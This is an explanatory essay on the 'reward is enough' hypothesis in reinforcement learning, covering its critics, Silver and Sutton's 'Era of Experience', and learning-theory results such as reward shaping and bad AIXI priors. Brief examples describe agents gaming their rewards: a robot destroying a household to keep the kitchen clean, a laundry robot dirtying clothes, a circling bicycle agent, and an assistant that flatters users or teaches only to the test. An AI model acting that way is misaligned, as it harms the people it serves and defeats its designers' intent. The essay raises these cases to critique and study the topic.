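The pebble collector receives +1 whenever it picks up a round pebble. It could earn some reward by wandering along a beach, but to earn as much as possible, it might have to understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry rock and shape it into new pebbles, and eventually build a company.

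The argument behind these examples has five steps:

1. In a rich environment, no agent can earn the highest reward without perception, memory, planning, social skill and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence.
2. An agent that maximises reward does whatever earning the highest reward requires.
3. Therefore an agent that maximises reward in a rich environment will have those abilities.
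4. A powerful agent that learns by trial and error in such an environment will come close to maximising its reward.
5. Therefore such a learner will acquire those abilities in practice.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the reward-is-enough hypothesis. It covers any agent that maximises reward, whether evolution shaped it, an engineer programmed it or it learned by a method nobody has invented yet. Steps 4 and 5 make up Silver and colleagues' conjecture, which is about learning agents and, if true, would offer a way to build general AI. A sceptic could accept the hypothesis and still doubt that any practical learner will come close to maximising reward.

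Step 2 is true almost by definition, but it applies only to agents that really do maximise reward, and step 4 promises only that a learner will come close. Let $J^*$ be the highest expected return in some environment, and $J_{-A}$ the highest that an agent without ability $A$ can get. If a learner's return falls short of the best by $\varepsilon$, the argument guarantees that it has ability $A$ only when

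$$J^* - J_{-A} > \varepsilon$$

Suppose the best possible squirrel stores 100 nuts and the best squirrel that never bluffs stores 97. A squirrel that stores 98 must sometimes bluff, but one that stores 95 might never bluff. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for abilities that greatly increase reward, such as sight. It is less plausible for abilities that add only a little to an already high reward, as conversation might for a kitchen robot.

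Silver and colleagues support step 1 by going through abilities that researchers usually study as separate problems. An image classifier typically learns from labelled pictures, and its training may treat every mistake alike. For an animal, the harm from mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the animal is walking or swimming. The animal can also turn its head for a better look, which takes time and energy. A reward for staying alive covers all of these considerations and also explains why the animal needs to recognise crocodiles.

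They make a similar point about dealing with others. Game theorists often look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each with equal probability, which breaks even on average against anyone. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper gains 0.25 points a game on average, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. An agent that maximises reward would learn to exploit that habit, and to become less predictable once the opponent adapted.

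"Reward Is Enough" argues that learning is necessary because memory is limited. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and faced polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No brain could store in advance everything needed for all of these lives, so each person has to learn what their own life requires.

### Why the choice of reward might matter little

Different goals often require the same abilities. A squirrel would have to see, climb and find food whether it maximised its lifespan or its number of offspring. A kitchen robot rewarded for healthy meals or for its user's approval would need to recognise a saucepan in either case. Silver and colleagues conclude that the route to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward.

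The argument holds only if the reward is hard to exhaust. If the pebble collector earned +1 for its first pebble and nothing afterwards, one trip to the beach would earn all the available reward. The squirrel would need hardly any of its abilities in a cage with a full feeder. The agent in Booth and colleagues' study also found an easy way to maximise a badly chosen reward, which was to stand by the water and drink for ever.

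A rich world may also offer easy ways to earn reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that a robot could keep a kitchen permanently clean by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the milder example of a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so it can wash them again.

A defender can reply that getting rid of a household also takes perception and planning, so the robot would still be intelligent. But it would no longer need to understand conversation or get on with children, abilities that the reward for cleanliness was supposed to produce. So the choice of reward may matter little for whether an agent becomes capable in some way, but it strongly affects which abilities the agent acquires and how it uses them. Glukhov adds that nobody could let a robot learn by trial and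 error that it must not kill, so its designer has to supply that rule beforehand.

### Prediction, imitation and recorded data

Silver and colleagues also argue that the main alternatives to reward are not enough. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience, but they say it gives the agent no principle for choosing actions. Imitation supplies actions, but only ones people already take, so it helps little with goals people don't have or in places they don't live.

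Recorded data has a similar limit. A large collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can try an idea, discover what it doesn't know and look for the missing information. The same applies to language, in their view, because people sometimes need new ways of talking about a new disease or a rival's new grievance, and no existing text contains them.

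Silver and colleagues also consider two broader theories. They treat evolution as a case of reward maximisation, with reproductive success as the reward. The second theory is the *free energy principle*, according to which brains work to minimise surprise. Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise cannot direct an agent towards a wide variety of goals. Chen describes a well-known puzzle for the theory: an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there.

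The argument against prediction is weaker than the one against recorded data. A model that predicts what a skilled person would do next can choose actions without any reward, by doing what it predicts. The remaining claim is that such a model will fail when the solution is too far from anything in its data. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can generalise from recorded examples, but say that it will always do so imperfectly. People also generalise imperfectly, and they are intelligent. The argument gives a good reason to think that acting and seeing the results adds something to recorded data, but it doesn't show that an agent without a reward can't be intelligent.

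### What they concede

Silver and colleagues accept that agents need innate knowledge in some environments, which comes from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. They expect this knowledge to make up a smaller share of what an agent knows in richer environments and over longer lives, because an agent can hold only a limited amount of it and useful innate knowledge is hard to construct.

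"Reward is Enough" offers no theoretical guarantee of *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn from a reasonable amount of experience. How quickly and how far abilities develop will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (the assumptions it starts with). The paper also accepts that learning could fail in an artificially constructed environment. It conjectures only that powerful learners will succeed in practice in complex environments such as the natural world.

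Given these concessions, no proof that learning is hopeless in the worst case can refute the conjecture. The concessions also leave so much open that two people could both accept the conjecture while one expects general intelligence after a year of training and the other after a billion years.

### Whether reward is too thin a signal

A win or a loss at the end of a game gives a learner at most one bit of information, while a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale picture can hold 32,768 bits. This difference is a natural reason to doubt that reward could teach an agent everything it needs to know about the world.

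Silver and colleagues reply that an effective agent can use other signals to help it maximise reward. One comes from its own estimates of value. Suppose the squirrel moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $R$. It can compare its old estimate $V(s)$ with what it now expects:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

If $\delta$ is positive, the squirrel raises its estimate for $s$. For example, if it has learned that an oak tree is worth 0.8 and it walks there from a clearing it values at 0, then with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta$ is 0.72, even though the squirrel hasn't eaten anything. It then values the clearing more, and later it will also value the path to the clearing more. One nut can therefore lead to learning on many steps that bring no reward.

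An agent can also build a *world model*, which predicts what it will observe after each action. The agent can test the model against every observation, whether or not it receives a reward, and use the model to plan. It can also learn by watching others, as a baby learns from its mother.

The three answers help in different ways. Value estimates spread information that came from reward, so if every estimate starts at zero, the agent learns nothing from them until it finds its first nut. World models and observation of others add information that the reward doesn't contain. If the agent learns mostly from these, reward is enough as the *objective* of learning but not as its only source of information. Silver and colleagues seem to accept that reading, but readers who take their paper's title literally may expect a stronger claim.

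### Is the hypothesis trivial?

Any fixed policy maximises some reward function, so an observer can trivially describe any behaviour as reward-maximising, even a squirrel sitting still. Silver and colleagues avoid this triviality by starting from simple rewards. A reward for relief from hunger is defined without reference to memory, so the claim that a hungry squirrel needs memory is informative.

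Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that this reasoning is circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they measure success by reward, so he thinks that explaining intelligence by reward maximisation explains nothing. He compares their explanation to Molière's joke about the doctor who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

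The objection works against the general statement that good reward maximisers are intelligent, which does follow from the definitions, but not against the claim about particular abilities. The definition of a goal doesn't mention language or memory, and an agent without them might do just as well in some rich world.

Roitblat also doubts that every ability exists because it brought reward. He borrows an example that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made famous in 1979. St Mark's in Venice has decorated, roughly triangular spaces between its arches, called spandrels. Any building with arches like these will have such spaces, even though they look designed for their decoration. Some mental abilities could be by-products in the same way. This makes the hypothesis more testable, because researchers can change an artificial environment so that some ability no longer brings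 reward, and see whether agents still develop it.

The hypothesis is much harder to test on animals and people, because it doesn't specify which reward they maximise. If the reward is reproductive success and evolution does the maximising, the existence of humans proves that reward can be enough. But that reading offers little guidance on how to build a machine, since natural selection took billions of years. If the reward is a signal that guides learning within one lifetime, the claim is more interesting but much less certain. Silver and colleagues discuss both readings, and suggest that evolution may account for a baby's brain, while learning from an internal reward accounts for the adult's.

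Chen argues instead that defining intelligence as reward maximisation overrates greed. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could have more sweets if they waited, and Chen argues that the definition would count an agent that takes as much as it can at every moment as more intelligent than one that waits. This confuses the next reward with the return. If waiting takes five steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, two marshmallows later are worth 1.18 and one now is worth 1, so waiting maximises the return. Chen's worry about measurement is more convincing. A person solving a puzzle may care more about enjoying it than about the score, so the score is a poor guide to how well they maximise their own reward.

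### Structure in the set-up

Roitblat's main objection is that designers build much of the intelligence into the problem before learning starts. Rewards "select among available alternatives", he writes, "but they cannot create those alternatives". AlphaZero, for example, received the rules, a method for searching through possible moves and a network that output probabilities for moves. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that it couldn't pile up the stones in Go. Roitblat sees the same pattern in B. F. Skinner's laboratory, where rats tended to touch levers and pigeons pecked at lit discs before they were rewarded for it.

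There are good replies to the general claim. Silver and colleagues count everything outside the decision-maker, including the agent's body, as part of the environment, so the available actions are part of the problem they describe. They also never say that learning starts from nothing. Roitblat takes the phrase "tabula rasa" from an earlier paper on AlphaZero, where it means learning without human knowledge of the particular game. Selection can also create new things by combining old ones. An agent with four moves has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves, and a designer who supplies the moves hasn't specified which sequences are useful.

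But the objection does weaken the evidence for the conjecture. People had turned Go into a problem with clear states, legal moves and a definite result before the program began to learn, whereas a squirrel does not get its problem in that form. Success at Go is therefore little evidence that reward could lead an agent to work out its own way of representing an unfamiliar problem, which Roitblat considers essential to general intelligence.

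### Behaviourism and human motives

Behaviourists such as Skinner explained what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs because an agent can construct and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states but gave them a minor role. He matches stimuli with states, responses with actions and reinforcement with reward, and concludes that the hypothesis revives an old theory.

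The hypothesis does resemble Skinner's view, but that doesn't settle whether it is true. The two also differ in an important way over internal states. To build an agent that predicts several possible futures and picks one, a designer must understand that process, whereas Skinner thought a scientist could largely ignore what went on inside the animal.

A deeper worry comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", "hideous", or something unrelated to the painting. Skinner could always suppose that some feature of the painting, together with some past reward, had produced the remark. But he could not identify the feature or the reward independently of the remark, so his theory could accommodate any remark without predicting it.

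Glukhov finds the same weakness when he considers money as a reward. He says that a typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing or lose slightly, and that many criminals would earn more from legal work. One answer is that innovators and criminals also want other things, such as fulfilment or status. Glukhov replies that if the reward can include anything a person might care about, nobody can say what it is. This is a fair objection to using the hypothesis to explain individual human choices. It is weaker for artificial agents, because the designer writes the reward down and can check whether behaviour follows from it.

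### Several learning signals in one brain

Another objection is that a brain could not learn well if a single reward trained every part of it. A young songbird, for example, has to practise its song. The part of its brain that controls the notes should receive more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food needs nearly the opposite, because practice is most useful when the song is bad. Giving the two parts different reward signals solves the problem.

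Perception raises a similar difficulty. If a gazelle's brain generated a strongly negative reward whenever the gazelle saw a lion, and that reward also trained the visual system, the easiest way to increase reward would be to stop detecting lions. The visual system needs a signal that favours accuracy, such as whether its predictions come true.

One reply is that a good enough learner with a long enough life could manage with a single reward. It would discover that practising a bad song leads to more reward later, and that failing to notice lions leads to being bitten. Real birds don't live long enough to learn everything this way. Experiments by Satinder Singh and colleagues with hungry and thirsty agents showed why an additional internal reward can help a limited learner. Singh also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, which accepts in a footnote that an agent's internal reward may differ from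 the goal it serves.

The hypothesis is therefore defensible if it means that one overall objective can explain why all the parts are there, but not if it means that one signal should train all of them. An engineer still has to decide which signals go to which parts, and the hypothesis doesn't help with that decision.

### Reward and the agent's own goal

AI safety researchers often warn against assuming that an agent trained on a reward will want the reward. During training, the reward determines which behaviours become more likely, and the agent's eventual goals depend on which behaviours happened to earn reward.

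Suppose an agent trains in the grid world, where the goal is always in the top-right corner. It might learn to head for the goal or for the corner. Both policies earn the same return in training, so the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns. If someone then moves the goal, an agent that learned to head for the corner will still navigate competently, but to the corner instead of the goal.

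This leaves the hypothesis mostly intact, because Silver and colleagues say only that abilities can be *understood* as serving reward, and an agent might need the same abilities whatever goal it actually pursues. They also describe agents that never stop learning, so an agent that kept going to an empty corner would get less reward and could change its habits. But it would do so only after making the mistake, which is too late if the mistake is serious.

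The point undermines the more dramatic predictions about the pebble collector, because training can strengthen only behaviour that an agent has tried. A collector that has always found enough pebbles on the beach might keep collecting there and never try a quarry, even though a quarry would have brought far more reward.

### From one reward to an "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton return to the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), after several years in which language models learned a wide range of skills from human writing. They call this generality sweeping, but argue that human data is running short in fields such as mathematics and science, and that systems that only imitate people are unlikely to surpass them in many important areas. They want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions.

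Silver and Sutton's main proposal about reward is that it should be *grounded*, meaning that it measures what happened in the world. If a person eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, that report is grounded even though it comes from a human, because it describes a result. An expert who approves the cake's recipe after reading it is judging in advance. Silver and Sutton think judging in advance limits what an agent can discover, because the agent gets no credit for a good idea that the expert fails to appreciate.

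The essay repeats the 2021 hypothesis more cautiously. Silver and Sutton say there is "an argument" that one grounded signal could be enough for broad intelligence, but acknowledge that pursuing a single signal doesn't seem to give people an AI they can steer. They suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs one number as the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for a user learning Spanish.

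The user's satisfaction then helps to adjust this network. If $r_\phi$ is the reward that the network produces with settings $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi$ is the policy an agent learns from it, the aim is to find

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi_\phi)\big]$$

where $U$ measures the user's feedback. This has the same structure as Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward, with user feedback in place of fitness. There is still one number at the top. But the choice of reward, which hardly mattered when the question was whether intelligence would appear, matters again once the agent has to be useful.

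Silver and Sutton hope that such a system could correct its mistakes. If an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise a target when others start to game it, and acknowledge that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. This kind of correction also depends on people noticing the problem in time and giving honest, well-informed feedback. An assistant could raise a user's satisfaction by flattering them, or raise their exam results by teaching only what the exam covers. Silver and Sutton also warn that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

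The essay's leading example shows that experience and human data can work together. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. We can't tell from this thousand-to-one ratio how far AlphaProof would have got without the human proofs.

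Sutton had argued for reducing the human contribution well before this. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to his 2019 "bitter lesson", which holds that methods that use a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge eventually beat those that rely on human insight.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company based on the same idea. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an interview reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. The Decoder also reports that some researchers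 at DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, still expect language models to achieve a great deal.

In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) calls this Europe's largest seed investment. The company had no established commercial product at the time, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). In June it arranged to use Google's cloud computing to train what it calls "superlearners", according to Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026). By September it had hired six people as cofounders, which it confirmed to Kahn. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The money and the hires show that experienced people think the conjecture is worth testing, but they are not evidence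 that it is true.

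## Theorems on learning: what a reward function leaves the learner to discover

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner will need. Learning theorists prove such guarantees, and for some tasks they prove that no guarantee is possible. A combination lock is a good first example, because its reward function is trivial to write but almost useless to learn from.

### A combination lock

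The lock opens after 20 correct moves, each of which is north, east, south or west. The learner enters all 20 moves, then receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. It gets no other sign of whether a move was right.

There are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. Each failed attempt rules out one of them and gives no clue which of the others is correct. A learner that never repeats a sequence and makes 1,000 attempts a second will need about 17 years on average to open the lock. A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the learner already knows how each move extends the sequence, so a better world model would add nothing, and its value estimates all stay at 0 until the lock first opens. A reward of 0 or 1 carries a full bit of information only when both outcomes are equally likely, and the first failure at this lock carries about a trillionth of a bit.

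If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct move up to the first mistake, the learner can work out the moves one at a time. It makes at most three wrong guesses for each move, so it fails at most 60 times. But this is essentially the reward for following a prescribed policy, and its designer has to know the combination, whereas the designer of the original reward only had to recognise an open lock. Each of the 20 moves is a choice among four, which takes two bits to specify, so the designer supplies 40 bits.

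Prior knowledge can replace some of this help. The table shows how often the learner fails, on average, with different rewards and different knowledge.

| The learner receives reward | The learner already knows | Bits supplied in advance | Average failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the lock opens | Nothing | 0 | 550 billion |
| Only when the lock opens | No move occurs twice in a row | 8 | 2.3 billion |
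| Only when the lock opens | Two candidates for each move | 20 | 520,000 |
| After 10 correct moves and when the lock opens | Nothing | 20 | 1 million |
| After each correct move | Nothing | 40 | 30 |

Twenty bits of information about a lock's combination save the learner roughly the same amount of work whether they are in its prior or in the reward function. If the learner is rewarded only for opening the lock, each missing bit doubles the number of combinations it has to search.

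### Adding hints without changing the task

The per-move reward for the lock doesn't change the task, because the sequence that earns the most reward also opens the lock. Other hints can change it. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received extra reward for moving towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned the bonus on each approach and lost nothing when it rode away.

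Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

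$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, the hints add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return whatever the agent does, so policies that start in the same state keep the same ranking.

Suppose two neighbouring cells have potentials of 0.5 and 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent in the first cell gets 0.04 for moving to the second and −0.15 for moving back. The discounted hints add up to −0.5 whether it moves back and forth forever or goes straight to the goal, so they give it no incentive to go in circles.

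The formula also explains why adding 0.2 to every reward in the grid world made the agent prefer to stay in the start cell. A potential of −2 in every cell produces this bonus, since $0.9 \times (-2) - (-2) = 0.2$. But the potential must return to 0 at the end of the episode, so the final step should have earned a bonus of 2 rather than 0.2. With that correction, every behaviour gains exactly 2, and reaching the goal in five moves is again the best.

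Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy look best in some environments. Other changes may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know more about that environment to be sure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

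These results guarantee that a hint does no damage to the task, but they don't guarantee that it helps. The ideal potential is $V^*$, the value of each state under the best policy. The reward for a step then becomes

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

On average this is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the learner only needs to look one step ahead. At the lock, with a discount factor of 0.9, the start has a value of $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.135. A correct first move therefore earns 0 and a wrong one earns about −0.135, so a mistake affects the reward immediately. But the designer can't calculate these values without knowing which moves are correct, and specifying those moves takes the same 40 bits as before.

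Designers usually have to settle for a rough potential. Ng and colleagues give methods for building one from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals an agent has reached. In the grid, a potential based on straight-line distance would not account for the fire or the wall. The best policy would stay the same, but the added rewards might draw the agent towards the fire early in training and slow its learning.

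For Q-learning, hints given through a potential-based reward are exactly equivalent to prior knowledge. Suppose one learner receives the extra reward and starts with value estimates of 0, while another receives only the ordinary reward but starts with estimates equal to $\Phi$. If both have the same experience, they make identical corrections at every step, because the potentials in the first learner's reward take the place of those in the second learner's estimates. Their estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that compares actions by the differences between their estimates gives both learners the same action probabilities. A potential-based reward thus acts as a prior, which is where Sutton and Barto say knowledge of how to achieve the goal belongs.

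### No free lunch

If every combination is equally likely, no order of trying them is better than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready generalised this observation in 1997, in one of the *no-free-lunch* theorems. Suppose that a search method tries one option after another, never repeats itself, and may use its earlier results to choose what to try next. For any two such methods $A$ and $B$, and any series of results $y_1, \ldots, y_m$,

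$$\sum_f P(y_1,\ldots,y_m \mid f, A) = \sum_f P(y_1,\ldots,y_m \mid f, B)$$

The sum gives equal weight to every function $f$ that could assign results to the options. All search methods have the same average performance over these functions.

For example, if three options each give a reward of 0 or 1, there are eight possible reward functions. Any method finds a reward of 1 on its first try in four of the eight, within two tries in six, and within three tries in seven. Learning from the first result doesn't help, because each untried option still gives a 1 in exactly half of the functions consistent with that result.

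So no learner is best for every conceivable reward function, and a learner with an advantage on some of them has a disadvantage on others. The importance of this result depends on giving every function equal weight in the average. Almost all of these functions are patternless tables, which real problems rarely resemble. There are fewer than $2^{n-20}$ computer programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than a table of $n$ bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a million of the possible tables.

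In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit it well. They also point to methods of *universal induction*, which prefer the shortest program that fits the data. A general preference for simplicity is enough to learn from any data that has a simple pattern, so a learner doesn't need a new prior for each problem.

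In the lock example, this preference for simplicity helps if the combination is simple. If the combination repeats the same four moves five times, a learner that tries short patterns first will find it within a few hundred attempts, since there are only 256 four-move patterns. The preference is useless if someone chose the combination at random.

The reply by Goldblum and colleagues is convincing for prediction, where the data doesn't depend on what the learner believes. But a reinforcement learner's beliefs determine which actions it tries, and therefore which data it sees.

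### How a bad prior can ruin an ideal reward maximiser

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines reward maximisation with a preference for simplicity. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment $\nu$ starts with a weight $w_\nu$ above zero, and simpler environments usually get more weight. The agent predicts its observations and rewards $e$, given its actions $a$, by averaging over all the environments:

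$$\xi(e \mid a) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e \mid a)$$

As evidence arrives, AIXI gives more weight to the environments that predicted it well. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under this weighted mixture of environments. No computer could run AIXI, but it is defined as having unlimited computation and never rules out a computable environment, so if any learner could succeed with reward alone, it seems AIXI could.

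Its weights depend on a choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For prediction, the choice makes little difference, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an agent that acts has no similar guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. It starts with any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always staying in the start cell, and an environment that looks completely ordinary as long as the agent follows this policy but gives it a reward of 0 forever after its first departure. They construct a prior that gives this environment a weight of $\tfrac12$ and the original mixture a weight of $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

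While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. The agent gives the threat a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are scaled to the same range, departing from the policy is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects a reward of 0.02 for obeying will obey, even if the true environment would give it a reward of 1 for doing almost anything else. It never discovers its mistake, because it would have to disobey to find out. If its task is to predict a series of bits, such a prior can keep it on a policy that gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing.

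Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for agents that care about only a fixed number of steps. This prior makes the observations during those steps independent of the agent's actions, so every policy looks equally good. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which prevents a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

These results also undermine a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments using weights like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own weights. With different weights, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent that does nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some weights.

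One could object to these priors because the programming languages behind them are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the language be easy to translate to and from an ordinary language leaves open which language counts as ordinary. The requirement may also exclude little. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, translating a program from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one adds at most seven bits. Describing the dogmatic language takes little more than describing the ordinary one and the chosen policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

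A dogmatic prior can be useful. Silver and colleagues' newborn gazelle runs from its first lion because of a belief it has never tested and could not safely test. That belief has the same structure as the dogmatic prior, with death in place of endless zeros. It is useful because lions really are dangerous, which the gazelle could not have learned from its own experience of running away.

The trouble is worst when mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter mention an exception for *ergodic* environments, in which an agent can always get back to where it was. An agent that averages over such environments eventually acts optimally if it also looks further and further ahead. For other environments, researchers have proposed making the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent repeatedly picks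 an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whatever its prior. But to do so, it has to explore by taking actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because the best achievable value from there may be very low. An agent's designer still has to decide which risks are worth taking to correct a prior, and the reward function doesn't determine that before the agent knows its environment.

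### Goals that can be stated but not learned with a guarantee

Even an agent that explores freely may be unable to guarantee good results. The clearest examples come from *linear temporal logic*, a language for describing what should happen over time. Its operators include F for "eventually" and G for "always". "F goal" means that the agent eventually reaches the goal, and "G up" could mean that a robot always keeps a pole upright. "F G up" would then mean that the pole eventually comes upright and stays there. The agent's task is to maximise the probability that the formula is true.

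Learning theorists usually ask for a guarantee that is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the learner must produce a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a limited number of samples. The limit can depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

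Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an efficient guarantee of this kind exists for a formula if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which we always know whether the formula is true. "Stay upright for the next two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay upright" do not.

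Their example has a starting room with two buttons. One button opens a door to the goal with probability $p$, and the other opens a door to a dead end with the same probability. If no door opens, the agent stays where it is and can press again. An agent that always presses the right button is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that always presses the wrong button never will. Until a door opens, though, the agent can't tell the buttons apart. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least this many presses:

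$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a 90% chance of choosing correctly, the agent needs at least 16 presses if $p$ is 0.1, at least 1,609 if $p$ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since it doesn't know $p$, no number of presses is enough for a guarantee. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on this example, with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the algorithms needed more and more samples as $p$ fell.

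Although this task has no learning guarantee, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with no discounting, expresses it exactly, because the expected return equals the probability of ever reaching the goal.

Discounting restores the guarantee but changes the task. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $p$ equal to one in a million, even the best policy has a value of only about 0.00001. The agent can press either button and still be within any reasonable tolerance of the best value, because discounting makes such a distant goal worth almost nothing.

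In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) turn this into a general condition. A task is learnable with a guarantee if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two histories that agree for the first $H$ steps differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 66 changes the return by less than 0.01. "Eventually reach the goal" fails the condition, because two histories can agree for any number of steps before one of them reaches the goal. The condition covers discounted rewards that depend on the past through a small machine that records progress, so memory alone doesn't make a task unlearnable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and this version of the guarantee doesn't require the number of samples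 to be practical.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot keep the original task by choosing the discounted reward more carefully. Suppose one route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. The other leads to a waiting room, where the agent has a small chance of reaching the goal on each step. The second route is better for the task because the agent is certain to arrive eventually. The table shows the value of each route when reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

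| Discount factor | Chance of leaving the waiting room per step | Value of the quick route | Value of the waiting room route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in a million | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A higher discount factor fixes the first case but fails if the waiting room is slower. Alur and colleagues show that every discounted reward has this problem, including rewards that depend on the whole history.

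Averaging the reward over all time works better. If the agent receives 1 on every step after it first reaches the goal, its expected long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching it. But for the task of returning to a place infinitely often, Alur and colleagues prove that no single finite reward machine works with average rewards in every environment. Any such machine must give a higher average reward to constant visits than to no visits, so it undervalues visits that continue forever but become extremely rare. They leave open whether a different machine for each set of states and actions would work.

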